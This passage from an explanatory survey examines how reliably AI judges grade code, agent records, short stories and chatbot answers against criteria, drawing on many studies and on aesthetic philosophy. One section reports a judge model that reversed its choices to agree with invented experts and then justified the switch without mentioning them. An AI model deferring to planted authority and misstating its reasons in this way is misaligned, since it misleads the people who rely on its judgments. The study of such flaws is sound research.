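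Models also seem able to do much of this prediction while writing code. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code repaired 64% of a sample of bugs when it was free to run tests and 63% when told not to. Repairs still had to pass tests to count. For repairs to security flaws, *PATCHEVAL* (2025) reports that an AI judge agreed with testing about 80% of the time. The judge could miss even a syntax error, which running the program would have revealed at once.

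### Judging how an agent worked

Some requirements concern how a programming agent works rather than the program it produces. For example, a company may want the agent to read a file before editing it, or never to reveal its hidden instructions. Tests of the finished program can't show whether the agent obeyed, so developers write these requirements as criteria and have an AI judge check the full record of the agent's actions.

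In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (June 2026) tested 18 AI judges on a benchmark called RuVerBench. For each item, the judge receives one output and one criterion, and answers whether the output meets the criterion. Of the 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern programming agents. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the programming records about 49,000, the length of a short book. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81. The researchers then rechecked and settled the disagreements.

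The agent met the criterion in 83% of the programming items, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives a judge that always answers yes a score of 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Programming agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
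| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best AI judges came close to the human judges, although the comparison slightly favours the humans because the final labels were based on their verdicts. Lin found that cheap and expensive judges hardly differed when they had the official answers. In this study, every judge had the same criterion, but the small Qwen model trailed GPT-5.4 by 18 points on the programming records. Even with a criterion such as "read before editing", a judge still has to find the relevant steps in a very long record and interpret them.

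Peng and colleagues had already removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so vague wording can't explain most of the errors. Some judges accepted partial evidence, and others added requirements of their own. In one case, the criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it for matching the user's language, which would be a sensible rule but wasn't the one it had been given. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite kind of mistake when it failed a report that described a safeguard correctly but never called it necessary.

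The researchers then varied the procedure with six of the judges on a fifth of the items. Telling a judge to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the programming records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on this material, although Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. These figures are rough, because the smaller set has only about 170 programming items and the agent broke the rule in perhaps 30 of them. A few changed verdicts can move a score by several points.

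Asking about several criteria at once had a much larger effect. With four or five criteria in one request, every judge did worse on the programming records, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The changes on the research reports were mostly small. The criteria and records were the same as before, so how well a judge applies a rule also depends on how many others it checks at once.

Repeating the question and taking the majority answer helped a little. If a judge is right with probability p each time, independently, the majority of three verdicts is right with probability

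p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three independent votes has a 0.8 chance of being correct, the majority has about a 0.90 chance, but if each has a 0.4 chance, the majority's chance falls to 0.35. Voting therefore corrects occasional slips but makes consistent misreadings worse. On the programming records, three to five votes usually brought most of the benefit, which was at best a little over four points. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the items.

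### Writing the specification

A proof that a program meets a formal specification covers every valid input, but somebody has to write the specification. For the function `where_largest`, a model might state and prove this theorem:

for every non-empty list, the function returns a position in the list

The theorem is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. It is also true of the faulty function, which always returns a position in the list, but not always the right one. The specification also has to state that no number in the list is larger than the one at that position.

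*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that most benchmarks in this field supply the specification and ask the model only for the program or the proof. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents a Python program and asked for a Lean version, tests, theorems stating what the program should do, and proofs. Lean accepted every file from OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code as well-formed, but it allows proofs to be left blank if the gaps are marked. Codex fully proved only 24% of the theorems it stated, and Claude Code proved 11%. On a scale from 0 to 1, their theorems scored about 0.10 for how well they matched human-approved theorems for the same programs. The highest score for any system was 0.156.

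The match score came from an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Claude Code was running on. To test whether such a judge can be trusted, Miranda and colleagues compared a different AI judge's scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.61, but only 0.38 when they compared rankings. An agent could also lose marks for stating sound theorems that differed from the approved ones, and the approved versions had complete proofs for only about 57% of their theorems. A score of 0.10 suggests a real weakness, but it doesn't show that 90% of the specifications were inadequate.

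Other results are more encouraging. Miranda and colleagues cite work by Sosso and colleagues in which Claude Code came close to a perfect score on CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems that also require a specification. In CLEVER the model starts from a description in words, whereas in VeriBench it has to infer what the program is supposed to do from the code, which is harder because the code shows what the program actually does, including its mistakes. Sosso and colleagues also found errors in CLEVER's own specifications and programs.

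A formal check can only compare a specification with another specification. *VERINA* (2025) uses automated provers to compare a model's specification with one that people trust, so people must first get the trusted one right. Even with a correct specification, a proof about the Lean version of a program guarantees nothing about the Python original unless the two behave alike, which VeriBench checks only with tests.

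A developer who can run a program has little reason to ask a judge what it does with a given input, because running it is more reliable than having any judge read the code. For code, the divided form of the view that criteria are enough is largely right about applying the standard, but too optimistic about writing one. The people who wrote SWE-bench's tests understood their software well, but they were checking their own repairs and had no reason to imagine every other correct one. When the tests wrongly fail a solution that their writers did not foresee, someone still has to notice the error.

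## Creative writing

When a SWE-bench test failed a correct program, a programmer could still explain why it was correct and write a better test. Some philosophers think nobody can do the same for a story, because no list of plain facts about a work is enough to show that it is graceful or moving. If they are right, an AI judge can't grade fiction by checking criteria alone, however well they are worded.

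### Why taste might have no rules

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale and thin, but seeing that it is delicate takes a sensitivity that Sibley called taste. A critic can explain that the vase is delicate because of its pale colours and slender curves, but another vase with those features may look merely insipid. Sibley held that no list of features, however long, would guarantee delicacy or grace. Such features can only rule out an aesthetic description. For example, a painting that consists of a few pale blue and grey bars can't be garish.

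Sibley also imagined someone who lacks taste and hides the lack by relying on rules of thumb and shrewd guesses. This person would often say the right thing, but a slight change in the object could make their judgment wrong. An AI judge that had only learned which features usually go with good writing would be in the same position, and we would expect it to misjudge a good story that a small change had spoiled.

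Kant thought that applying any rule takes judgement, and that no one can prove a poem is beautiful. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he holds that someone who calls a poem beautiful still expects everyone to agree. If a play doesn't please him, Kant writes, he will stop his ears when its defenders quote famous critics, and a hundred people praising a poem can't make him find it beautiful. Studies of AI judges usually treat the readers' average score as the correct answer, but for Kant that average would show what readers like, not whether they are right.

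The main objection is that critics do give general reasons. Monroe Beardsley argued in *On the Generality of Critical Reasons* (1962) that a feature is a reason to praise one work only if it also counts in favour of others. He looked for a more general reason behind apparent exceptions. In his view, a comic scene may improve one tragedy and spoil another because it raises the dramatic tension in the first and lowers it in the second, and tension is always a merit in a play. He thought critics' reasons ultimately rest on unity, complexity and intensity.

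This is a good reply to anyone who thinks critics have no standards, but a weaker objection to Sibley, who counted "unified" among the words that take taste to apply. Both views could be right, since a marking scheme for fiction could list qualities that always count in a story's favour, but a judge would still need taste, or something equivalent, to tell whether a particular story has them.

### A judge that gave nearly everything full marks

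*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared an AI judge with ordinary readers on 200 short stories. People wrote 100 of the stories for WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from one another's premises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models wrote 20 stories each from other premises on the forum.

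The 115 volunteer readers ranged from professors to people outside universities. They scored stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model that Meta released in December 2024. It received the same definitions as the readers and scored each dimension in a separate conversation, so that one score wouldn't influence the next.

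| Average score | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The readers rated the two sets similarly, with statistically significant differences only in elaboration and authenticity, where the AI stories scored higher. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 dimensions. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story a perfect 5, so those scores couldn't distinguish the best AI stories from the worst. Llama had written none of the stories, so the judge favored AI writing in general, for whatever reason.

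The researchers then asked whether the judge at least ranked the human stories as readers did. They used Kendall's tau, which compares how often two rankings put a pair of stories in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no association between the rankings. Tau was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity, and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest figure. Elaboration depends partly on visible features such as the amount of detail. Without ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers agreed on the order of about 62% of pairs. But the judge gave many stories the same score. Its creativity scores averaged 4.90, so the 100 human stories together fell only 10 points short of the maximum, and most of them must have received full marks.

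Tutone and colleagues don't report how far the readers agreed with one another, which makes the low correlations hard to interpret. They collected 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. If r is the reliability of one reader's score, the average of k readers has a reliability of

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

and a judge that knew exactly what readers in general think would still have a correlation of only √R with that average. (The same formula explains why 17 law professors together were so much more reliable than one in Nagl's survey.) If r is 0.3, the best possible correlation with 2.2 readers is about 0.70, and if r is 0.1 it is about 0.44. A tau of 0.23 corresponds very roughly to an ordinary correlation of 0.35. The judge may therefore have captured half of what there was to capture in the readers' view of creativity, or most of it. The result for surprise is bad on any assumption,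 unless the readers had no common view of which stories were surprising.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the study's design. The readers' scale ran from poor to excellent, but the judge's instructions defined 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality. A competent story could easily contain clear evidence of elaboration without being excellent. Effectiveness and usefulness depend on how well a story answers its premise, but the judge's prompt apparently included the story without its premise. The judge's scores on these two dimensions did not correlate significantly with the readers' scores.

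Translation could have made the two sets look more alike to the readers. Of the 115 volunteers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and each story was available in Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read them in an AI model's prose.

### Unexpected words and surprising stories

Some measures of creativity need no judge at all. One is perplexity, which shows how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a text of N words (strictly, tokens),

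perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln P(word | the words before it) ]

where P is the probability that the model gave to each word. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, their perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

Tutone and colleagues found that readers slightly preferred predictable texts, with a correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and effectiveness. The judge's scores also fell as perplexity rose, on all 11 dimensions, even when the researchers calculated perplexity with the judge model itself. The relationship was weak for surprise and creativity and moderate for originality and novelty. So the judge tended to give higher marks for originality to stories whose wording it could predict more easily, although we might expect original stories to be harder to predict.

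This is less strange than it sounds. The researchers see a deep inconsistency between the model's internal uncertainty and its stated verdicts, but perplexity concerns words, and a surprising story may use very ordinary ones. A spelling mistake raises perplexity, while the sentence "She had been dead for years" might hardly raise it. The result does show that a judge's mark for originality and a measure of how unusual the text is can't substitute for each other.

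Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, also found perplexity uninformative. Perplexity averaged 7.03 for narratives by people and 7.36 for narratives by models, but the scores overlapped so much that they could hardly separate the two groups. Another automatic measure, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording doesn't already appear on the web. In the Italian study, it correlated with the readers' creativity scores at 0.07.

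### Studies that found closer agreement

AI judges don't always prefer AI writing. In the study by Lu and colleagues, which included film synopses, an AI judge gave human narratives an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI narratives 2.02. The researchers had labelled the human texts as creative and the AI texts as uncreative, and graduate students agreed with such labels in 73% of the pairs they checked. However, the scores come from the best of several prompts, and verdicts on the same item were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time. The preference for AI stories in the Italian study may therefore be specific to Llama, the prompt or the kind of story.

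*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) found much closer agreement with people. The study used 100 texts by ordinary internet users and 100 by GPT-3.5. The texts were very short, often a single sentence about love or longing. Two raters first met to practise and compare their scoring, then answered 12 questions about each text on a 5-point scale.

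On the human texts, the intraclass correlation between the two raters was 0.67 for originality, 0.42 for fluency (correct and natural Persian), 0.45 for flexibility and 0.69 for elaboration. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the raters' average, it was 0.65, 0.39, 0.46 and 0.59, so Claude agreed with the raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4o agreed with the raters far less, with a correlation of −0.26 for fluency. The researchers chose Claude over GPT-4o because of its better agreement with the raters, so its figures would probably have been somewhat lower on a fresh set of texts.

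In a later study in *CLIN*, members of the same team tested seven judges on 200 texts from the same collection, with five raters and a 3-point scale (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026). On the human texts, the judges' average rank correlation with the raters was 0.40 for originality and 0.34 for creativity, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving a judge scored examples didn't help, and neither did having several models vote or debate. Rewording the questions changed the scores a good deal. Claude's scores for elaboration had a correlation of only 0.36 with its scores on a paraphrase of the same question.

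The team also tried replacing the judge with simple calculations. For elaboration, they counted the different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the". This count had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human scores, and it did significantly better than Claude on the texts written by humans. Grading elaboration in texts this short is apparently close to counting words, so a program can do it without understanding them. For originality, a measure that multiplied perplexity by a text's distance from others on its topic had a correlation of 0.45, about as good as Claude's. So perplexity can be useful when combined with another measure, at least for single sentences. The team didn't propose a calculation for emotion or attractiveness.

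Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write research proposals and had GPT-5.1 decide which of two was more original. The paper reports that two experts who checked a sample agreed with GPT-5.1 on originality 72.4% of the time, but the count it gives, 43 out of 60, is 71.7%. The experts agreed with each other on 13 of the 15 pairs they both judged.

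| Texts judged | Human raters | Scale | AI judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 forum stories (2026) | About 2 per story, mostly not specialists | 1 to 5 | 0.01 to 0.31 (Kendall's tau) |
| 200 short Persian texts (2025) | 2, after practice together | 1 to 5 | 0.39 to 0.69 (intraclass correlation, Claude) |
| 200 short Persian texts (2026) | 5 | 1 to 3 | 0.07 to 0.40 (rank correlation, average of 7 judges) |
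| Pairs of research proposals (2026) | 2 experts | Choice of two | About 72% of 60 verdicts |

These figures don't measure the same thing. A tau is usually smaller than the other correlations for the same level of agreement, and a judge that guessed would agree with 50% of choices between two options. With only 60 verdicts on proposals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 82%. Still, the choice of statistic probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the forum stories and the first Persian study. The Persian raters had practised together, and there is less to disagree about in a sentence than in a story.

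A further weakness of the proposal study is that GPT-5.1 was judging its own writing against another model's. It compared each new proposal with a reference proposal that it had itself reconstructed from the records of a funded project. GPT-5.1 also received the closest published paper to each proposal. A judge can assess originality partly as a factual matter by looking for the same idea in the earlier paper, but has no comparable document for deciding whether a story is moving.

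### Fourteen yes-or-no questions

Breaking a vague quality into narrower questions can make it easier to grade. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from 1966, measure people's creativity with tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted the tests' four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) to finished stories. Eight people who write or teach fiction proposed 126 measures, which the researchers reduced to 14 yes-or-no questions called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

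The assessor answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés, whether its turns are both surprising and appropriate, and whether it has a meaning below the surface. The assessor must give a reason for each answer, and the story's score is the number of tests it passes. The list resembles Beardsley's criteria in that one question is whether the parts form a unified whole. But Sibley thought no set of facts could settle whether words like "earned" and "appropriate" apply. Requiring a yes-or-no answer simplifies the scoring but does not make the question factual.

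Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Professionals had written 12 of the stories for *The New Yorker*, and three models of the time had written the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. The experts agreed only moderately on single tests (kappa 0.41), while their total scores correlated at 0.69. Totals are steadier because disagreements on single tests partly cancel out, but the wide gap between the two groups of stories also raises the correlation, since experts who could only tell the groups apart would still have produced similar totals.

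Three AI judges answered the same questions from expanded instructions, and their correlations with the experts were close to zero. The models date from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a standard can work moderately well for experts and still fail for a judge that receives it in writing.

The 2023 stories did far worse against human writing than those in the Italian study. Models improved greatly in between, but the comparison changed too. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts to compare AI stories with published fiction, whereas the Italian team asked mostly non-specialists to read posts from a forum.

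Later work on the Torrance questions has mostly replaced the yes-or-no answers or given the judge something to compare with. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) turned the questions into scales from 1 to 10 and had three models score a very large collection of stories. One model gave a 10 in 93% of its scores despite an instruction to use the whole scale, and the researchers dropped it. The other two agreed weakly (intraclass correlation 0.206). The researchers used these two models' reviews to train further models, but no person checked the scores, so a model trained on them may learn the reviewers' scoring habits along with any sound judgments about fiction.

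Liu and colleagues also cite a judge by Li and colleagues that compares a story with a reference story and chooses correctly between pairs up to 75% of the time. The reference may help by giving the judge an example of, say, an ending that is earned. But when Modarres and colleagues had judges compare Persian texts with a reference text, the results depended heavily on the choice of reference and were less reliable than ordinary scores.

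### Marks or comparisons

Schools have a similar choice when they assess pupils' stories. A teacher can score each story against a mark scheme, or several teachers can look at pairs of stories and say which is better. The second method, comparative judgement, uses no written criteria. A statistical model gives each story a number for quality, chosen so that the numbers fit the decisions as closely as possible. If two stories have the numbers a and b, the chance that teachers prefer the first is

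1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A story that wins three times out of four against another should therefore stand about 1.1 higher on this scale.

The company No More Marking sells comparative-judgement assessments to schools, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that the method is much more reliable than marking against a scheme. Comparative judgement also pools many decisions about each story, so a fair test would compare it with the average of several markers using a scheme. If the claim holds up, it is a problem for the view that criteria are enough, because it would mean that teachers agree well about writing without being told what to look for. They could still be agreeing on something superficial, such as length or spelling.

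The company tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 398 comparisons of 48 stories by ten-year-olds. Reversing the order of the stories changed 23% of its decisions. Teachers have almost no such bias, since they chose the story on the left in 51% of more than 37 million decisions. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring any particular story, but the bias still adds noise, so a developer needs more comparisons.

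Claude did even worse when told that two experts preferred the weaker story. It changed 75% of its decisions to comply, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%. In another trial, the company ended one story with praise from invented experts and the other with criticism. Claude switched its preference to the praised story, citing the story's clear organisation without mentioning the experts. A pupil could do the same, and random ordering would not prevent it. A newer model might resist this better.

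Comparing stories has an advantage over scoring them, because a judge that has to choose can't give every story a 5. Scoring had this problem in the Italian study and with the essays that the judges in Lin's experiment barely separated. But Tripathi and colleagues found that features unrelated to quality sway comparisons more easily than scores. A developer could therefore try both methods on a sample of stories that people have judged and keep the one that agrees better with their judgments.

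### Three explanations for poor agreement

A low correlation between an AI judge's ratings of stories and readers' ratings is consistent with three explanations. The readers may have no shared standard for the judge to match. They may share a standard that nobody can put into words, in which case the criteria in the prompt leave out what matters. Or the criteria may be adequate, but the judge may be unable to apply them.

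The first can't be a full explanation. Fiction experts agreed moderately on the Torrance questions, and the Persian raters agreed fairly well after practising together. But agreement varies with the question and the readers, and nobody knows how much readers agreed on the forum stories.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges use a different standard from people. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the importance of 26 considerations that people use in judging creative ideas. On average, the models rated only 17 as important. They rated novelty much as people do but gave low ratings to considerations such as brand and fashion. The models and three trained raters then scored 1,103 ideas for solving practical problems, and the correlation between the models' scores and the raters' was 0.50.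 For the two models with the broadest standards it was 0.52 and 0.49, and for the two with the narrowest it was 0.41. With only six models, some other difference between them could easily explain this pattern.

In another experiment by Lyu and colleagues, information about a product's market and reputation changed people's creativity ratings but left the models' ratings largely unchanged. If the aim is to predict people's ratings, the models did badly. But someone who thinks a famous brand shouldn't make an idea more creative would say the models judged better than the people did. Kant would probably have agreed, at least on the point that other people's approval proves nothing.

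A study could separate the three explanations by giving the same stories to experts, ordinary readers and an AI judge. All the stories should come from one kind of source, so that nobody can do well just by telling professionals from amateurs. About ten experts would judge every story without criteria, which would show whether they share a standard. Other experts would write down their criteria for judging as fully as they could. Half the ordinary readers would then use these criteria and half would not, while the AI judge would evaluate the stories both with and without them.

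| If the problem is that | Experts agree with one another | Criteria bring ordinary readers closer to the experts | Criteria bring the AI judge closer to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| readers share no standard | No | No | No |
| nobody can state the standard | Yes | No | No |
| the judge can't apply it | Yes | Yes | No |

The Torrance study came closest to this design, but no ordinary readers used its criteria. Its experts may have relied on taste they already had, so the study can't show whether the 14 questions contained the standard or only reminded the experts of it. If criteria failed to help ordinary readers, the readers could also have lacked the skill to apply them, though Sibley would say that the need for such skill is what he meant by a standard that words can't supply.

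The same study could test Sibley's prediction about slight changes. The researchers could take a story that the experts admire and replace its last line with one that spells out the moral. The vocabulary, the amount of detail and almost all the plot would stay the same, so a judge that relied on the usual signs of good writing would give both versions about the same mark.

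## Whether AI judges follow the criteria they are given

A judge that missed a story's spoiled last line could still have a full list of criteria in its prompt and mention each one in its reasons. It might have formed a general impression of the work, using habits from its training, and then fitted the criteria to that impression, although people usually assume that the criteria produced the grade. Its grades could be acceptable, but "checking rules" would be the wrong description of how it reached them. This would undermine the divided form of the view that criteria are enough, because examiners can't pass on their judgement through a marking scheme that the marker doesn't use.

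The grade alone doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have compared a judge's overall verdicts with its scores on each criterion, changed how much the judge was told, and in one case traced how a grade forms inside the model.

### Does the verdict follow from the criterion scores?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict. "Schematic adherence" is the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the judge's own criterion scores explain. To measure it, the researchers find the weights that best predict the verdict:

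verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style

They also try a more flexible formula that includes squares and products of the scores. Adherence is the better of the two values of

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared gaps between the verdicts and their average)

Suppose two judges compare answers on only two criteria, where +1 means that the first answer is better, −1 that the second is better, and 0 a tie. Both judges give the same criterion scores but different verdicts:

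| Question | Correctness | Style | First judge's verdict | Second judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A poem | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Another poem | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| More medical advice | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The first judge's verdict always equals its correctness score, so R² is 1. The top two rows have identical criterion scores, so any formula based on those scores must predict the same verdict for both. For the second judge, the best predictions are 0.5 for the top two rows and −0.5 for the bottom two. Each is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squared differences between the verdicts and their average of 0 add up to 2. R² is therefore 0.5, so the criterion scores leave half of the variation in the second judge's verdicts unexplained.

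The real judges varied widely:

| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges don't apply their criteria as instructed. But the second judge in the example may have done nothing wrong when it let correctness decide the medical questions and gave style equal weight for the poems. That weighting seems sensible, and the study's prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. One formula for all 500 questions can't capture weights that change from question to question, so some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following their instructions.

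Some of it also comes from missing data. When the researchers couldn't extract a score from a judge's response, they recorded a tie. This happened with 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores when it didn't reason, but with only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which seemed to follow its criteria least, therefore had far more artificial ties.

High adherence doesn't prove that a judge used its criteria. If a judge favored one answer overall and scored it higher on every criterion as a result, those scores would predict its verdict almost perfectly. The rank correlations between most of the criteria were above 0.93, which suggests this happened, since conciseness and completeness ought to conflict fairly often. So the measure can detect a verdict that departs from the judge's stated scores, but not scores that the judge adjusted to fit its verdict.

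### One rule at a time or all together

Judges combine their criterion scores much more predictably when the prompt includes instructions for doing so. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's model spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. A conversation that broke any rule counted as breaking the whole set. When a judge assessed each rule and then the whole set in a single response, its overall verdict almost always followed from its verdicts on the individual rules. The judges were newer and the task was different, but the result supports the suspicion that letting judges choose their own weights lowered the adherence figures for Arena-Hard Auto.

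However, the judges' verdicts on individual rules changed when they saw the other rules. For example, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot answered that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that the chatbot had broken the rule about regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly on between 65% and 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency.

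Liao and colleagues also compared the verdict on a whole set of rules with the verdict implied by judging each rule separately. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this growth occurs because checking more rules separately creates more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently for each rule, it will wrongly flag 4% of conversations that break no rules when it checks two rules separately, and 68% when it checks 57. But such random errors can't explain why the judges were more lenient on the same rule when they saw it among others.

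Leniency isn't always a mistake. Lawyers read each provision of a statute in light of the others, and a rule such as "be concise" should probably give way when another rule calls for a full explanation. The experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which of the conflicting verdicts was right. But the judges on RuVerBench, which has human labels, did worse on programming records when they checked several criteria at once, so some of these shifts are probably errors.

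Making a judge go through the rules one by one before it gives its overall verdict reduced the conflicts for three of the six judges and increased them for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

### How much detailed instructions add

If a judge relies on its criteria, it should agree with people less when it doesn't have them. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight collections of texts that people had already scored, including news summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to reasoning problems. The researchers told the judge to rate the quality of the text, gave it only the name of a criterion such as "logicality", or gave it a definition of the criterion and a description of what earns each score. They also calculated each text's perplexity (how hard it is for a model to predict), which requires no instructions.

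| Correlation with human scores | Perplexity | "Rate the quality" | Criterion named | Full criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Murugadoss and colleagues report an overall gain of at most 4% from more detailed instructions. Some judges gained more, but the average correlation for these six judges rose only from 0.30 to 0.34 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.36 when it spelled the criterion out. Full criteria helped most when the quality being judged was unusual. On one collection of stories, the average correlation was 0.27 when the prompt gave only the criterion's name and 0.34 when it gave the full criterion.

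For criteria concerned with how a text reads, such as fluency, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, compared with 0.44 for prompting. For harmlessness, one of these criteria, perplexity's correlation was exactly 1.000, which is hard to believe unless there were very few ratings. If we leave harmlessness out of the seven content criteria for which the paper gives separate figures, perplexity still averages 0.47 and prompting with full criteria averages 0.42. So a calculation that uses no definition of fluency can match people's fluency ratings better than a judge that is given one. Features unrelated to the criteria, such as an answer's length, can also sway judges.

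Naming the criterion was enough to improve most of the judges, so they did respond to their instructions. Like Lin's judges, whose marks hardly changed without the criteria, they may not have needed definitions of words such as "fluent". The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current judge probably needs fewer of the usual criteria explained.

To separate knowing a criterion from following it, researchers need criteria that conflict with what the judge would otherwise do. They could, for example, ask a judge to score the less fluent of two summaries higher. A judge that follows its criteria should reverse its usual marks, while one that grades by general impression should still score the more fluent summary higher. Murugadoss and colleagues leave tests of such contradictory instructions to future work.

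### Different judges, the same mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary AI judges with "decision models". A decision model receives the work and the criteria, and returns a probability for each permitted answer, such as "met" or "not met", without giving reasons. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The ordinary judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

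The researchers built nine panels of work from seven public benchmarks with human judgements. Two panels, of chemistry answers and health advice, had yes-or-no criteria. The other seven mostly had scales, and covered learners' essays, chatbot conversations, single replies and longer answers. The panels contained 5,003 pairings of a piece of work with a criterion. Every judge read the same wording for each criterion.

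Jev graded all nine panels for about six cents, while the ordinary judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate than they were in only 4 of 27 comparisons and more accurate in 4. The Decider was worse in 5 and better in 8. So writing out reasons often added little accuracy, at least with judges from the cheaper tier.

The models mostly made the same mistakes, even though they are so different. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels with scales. The ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On all seven panels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human raters.

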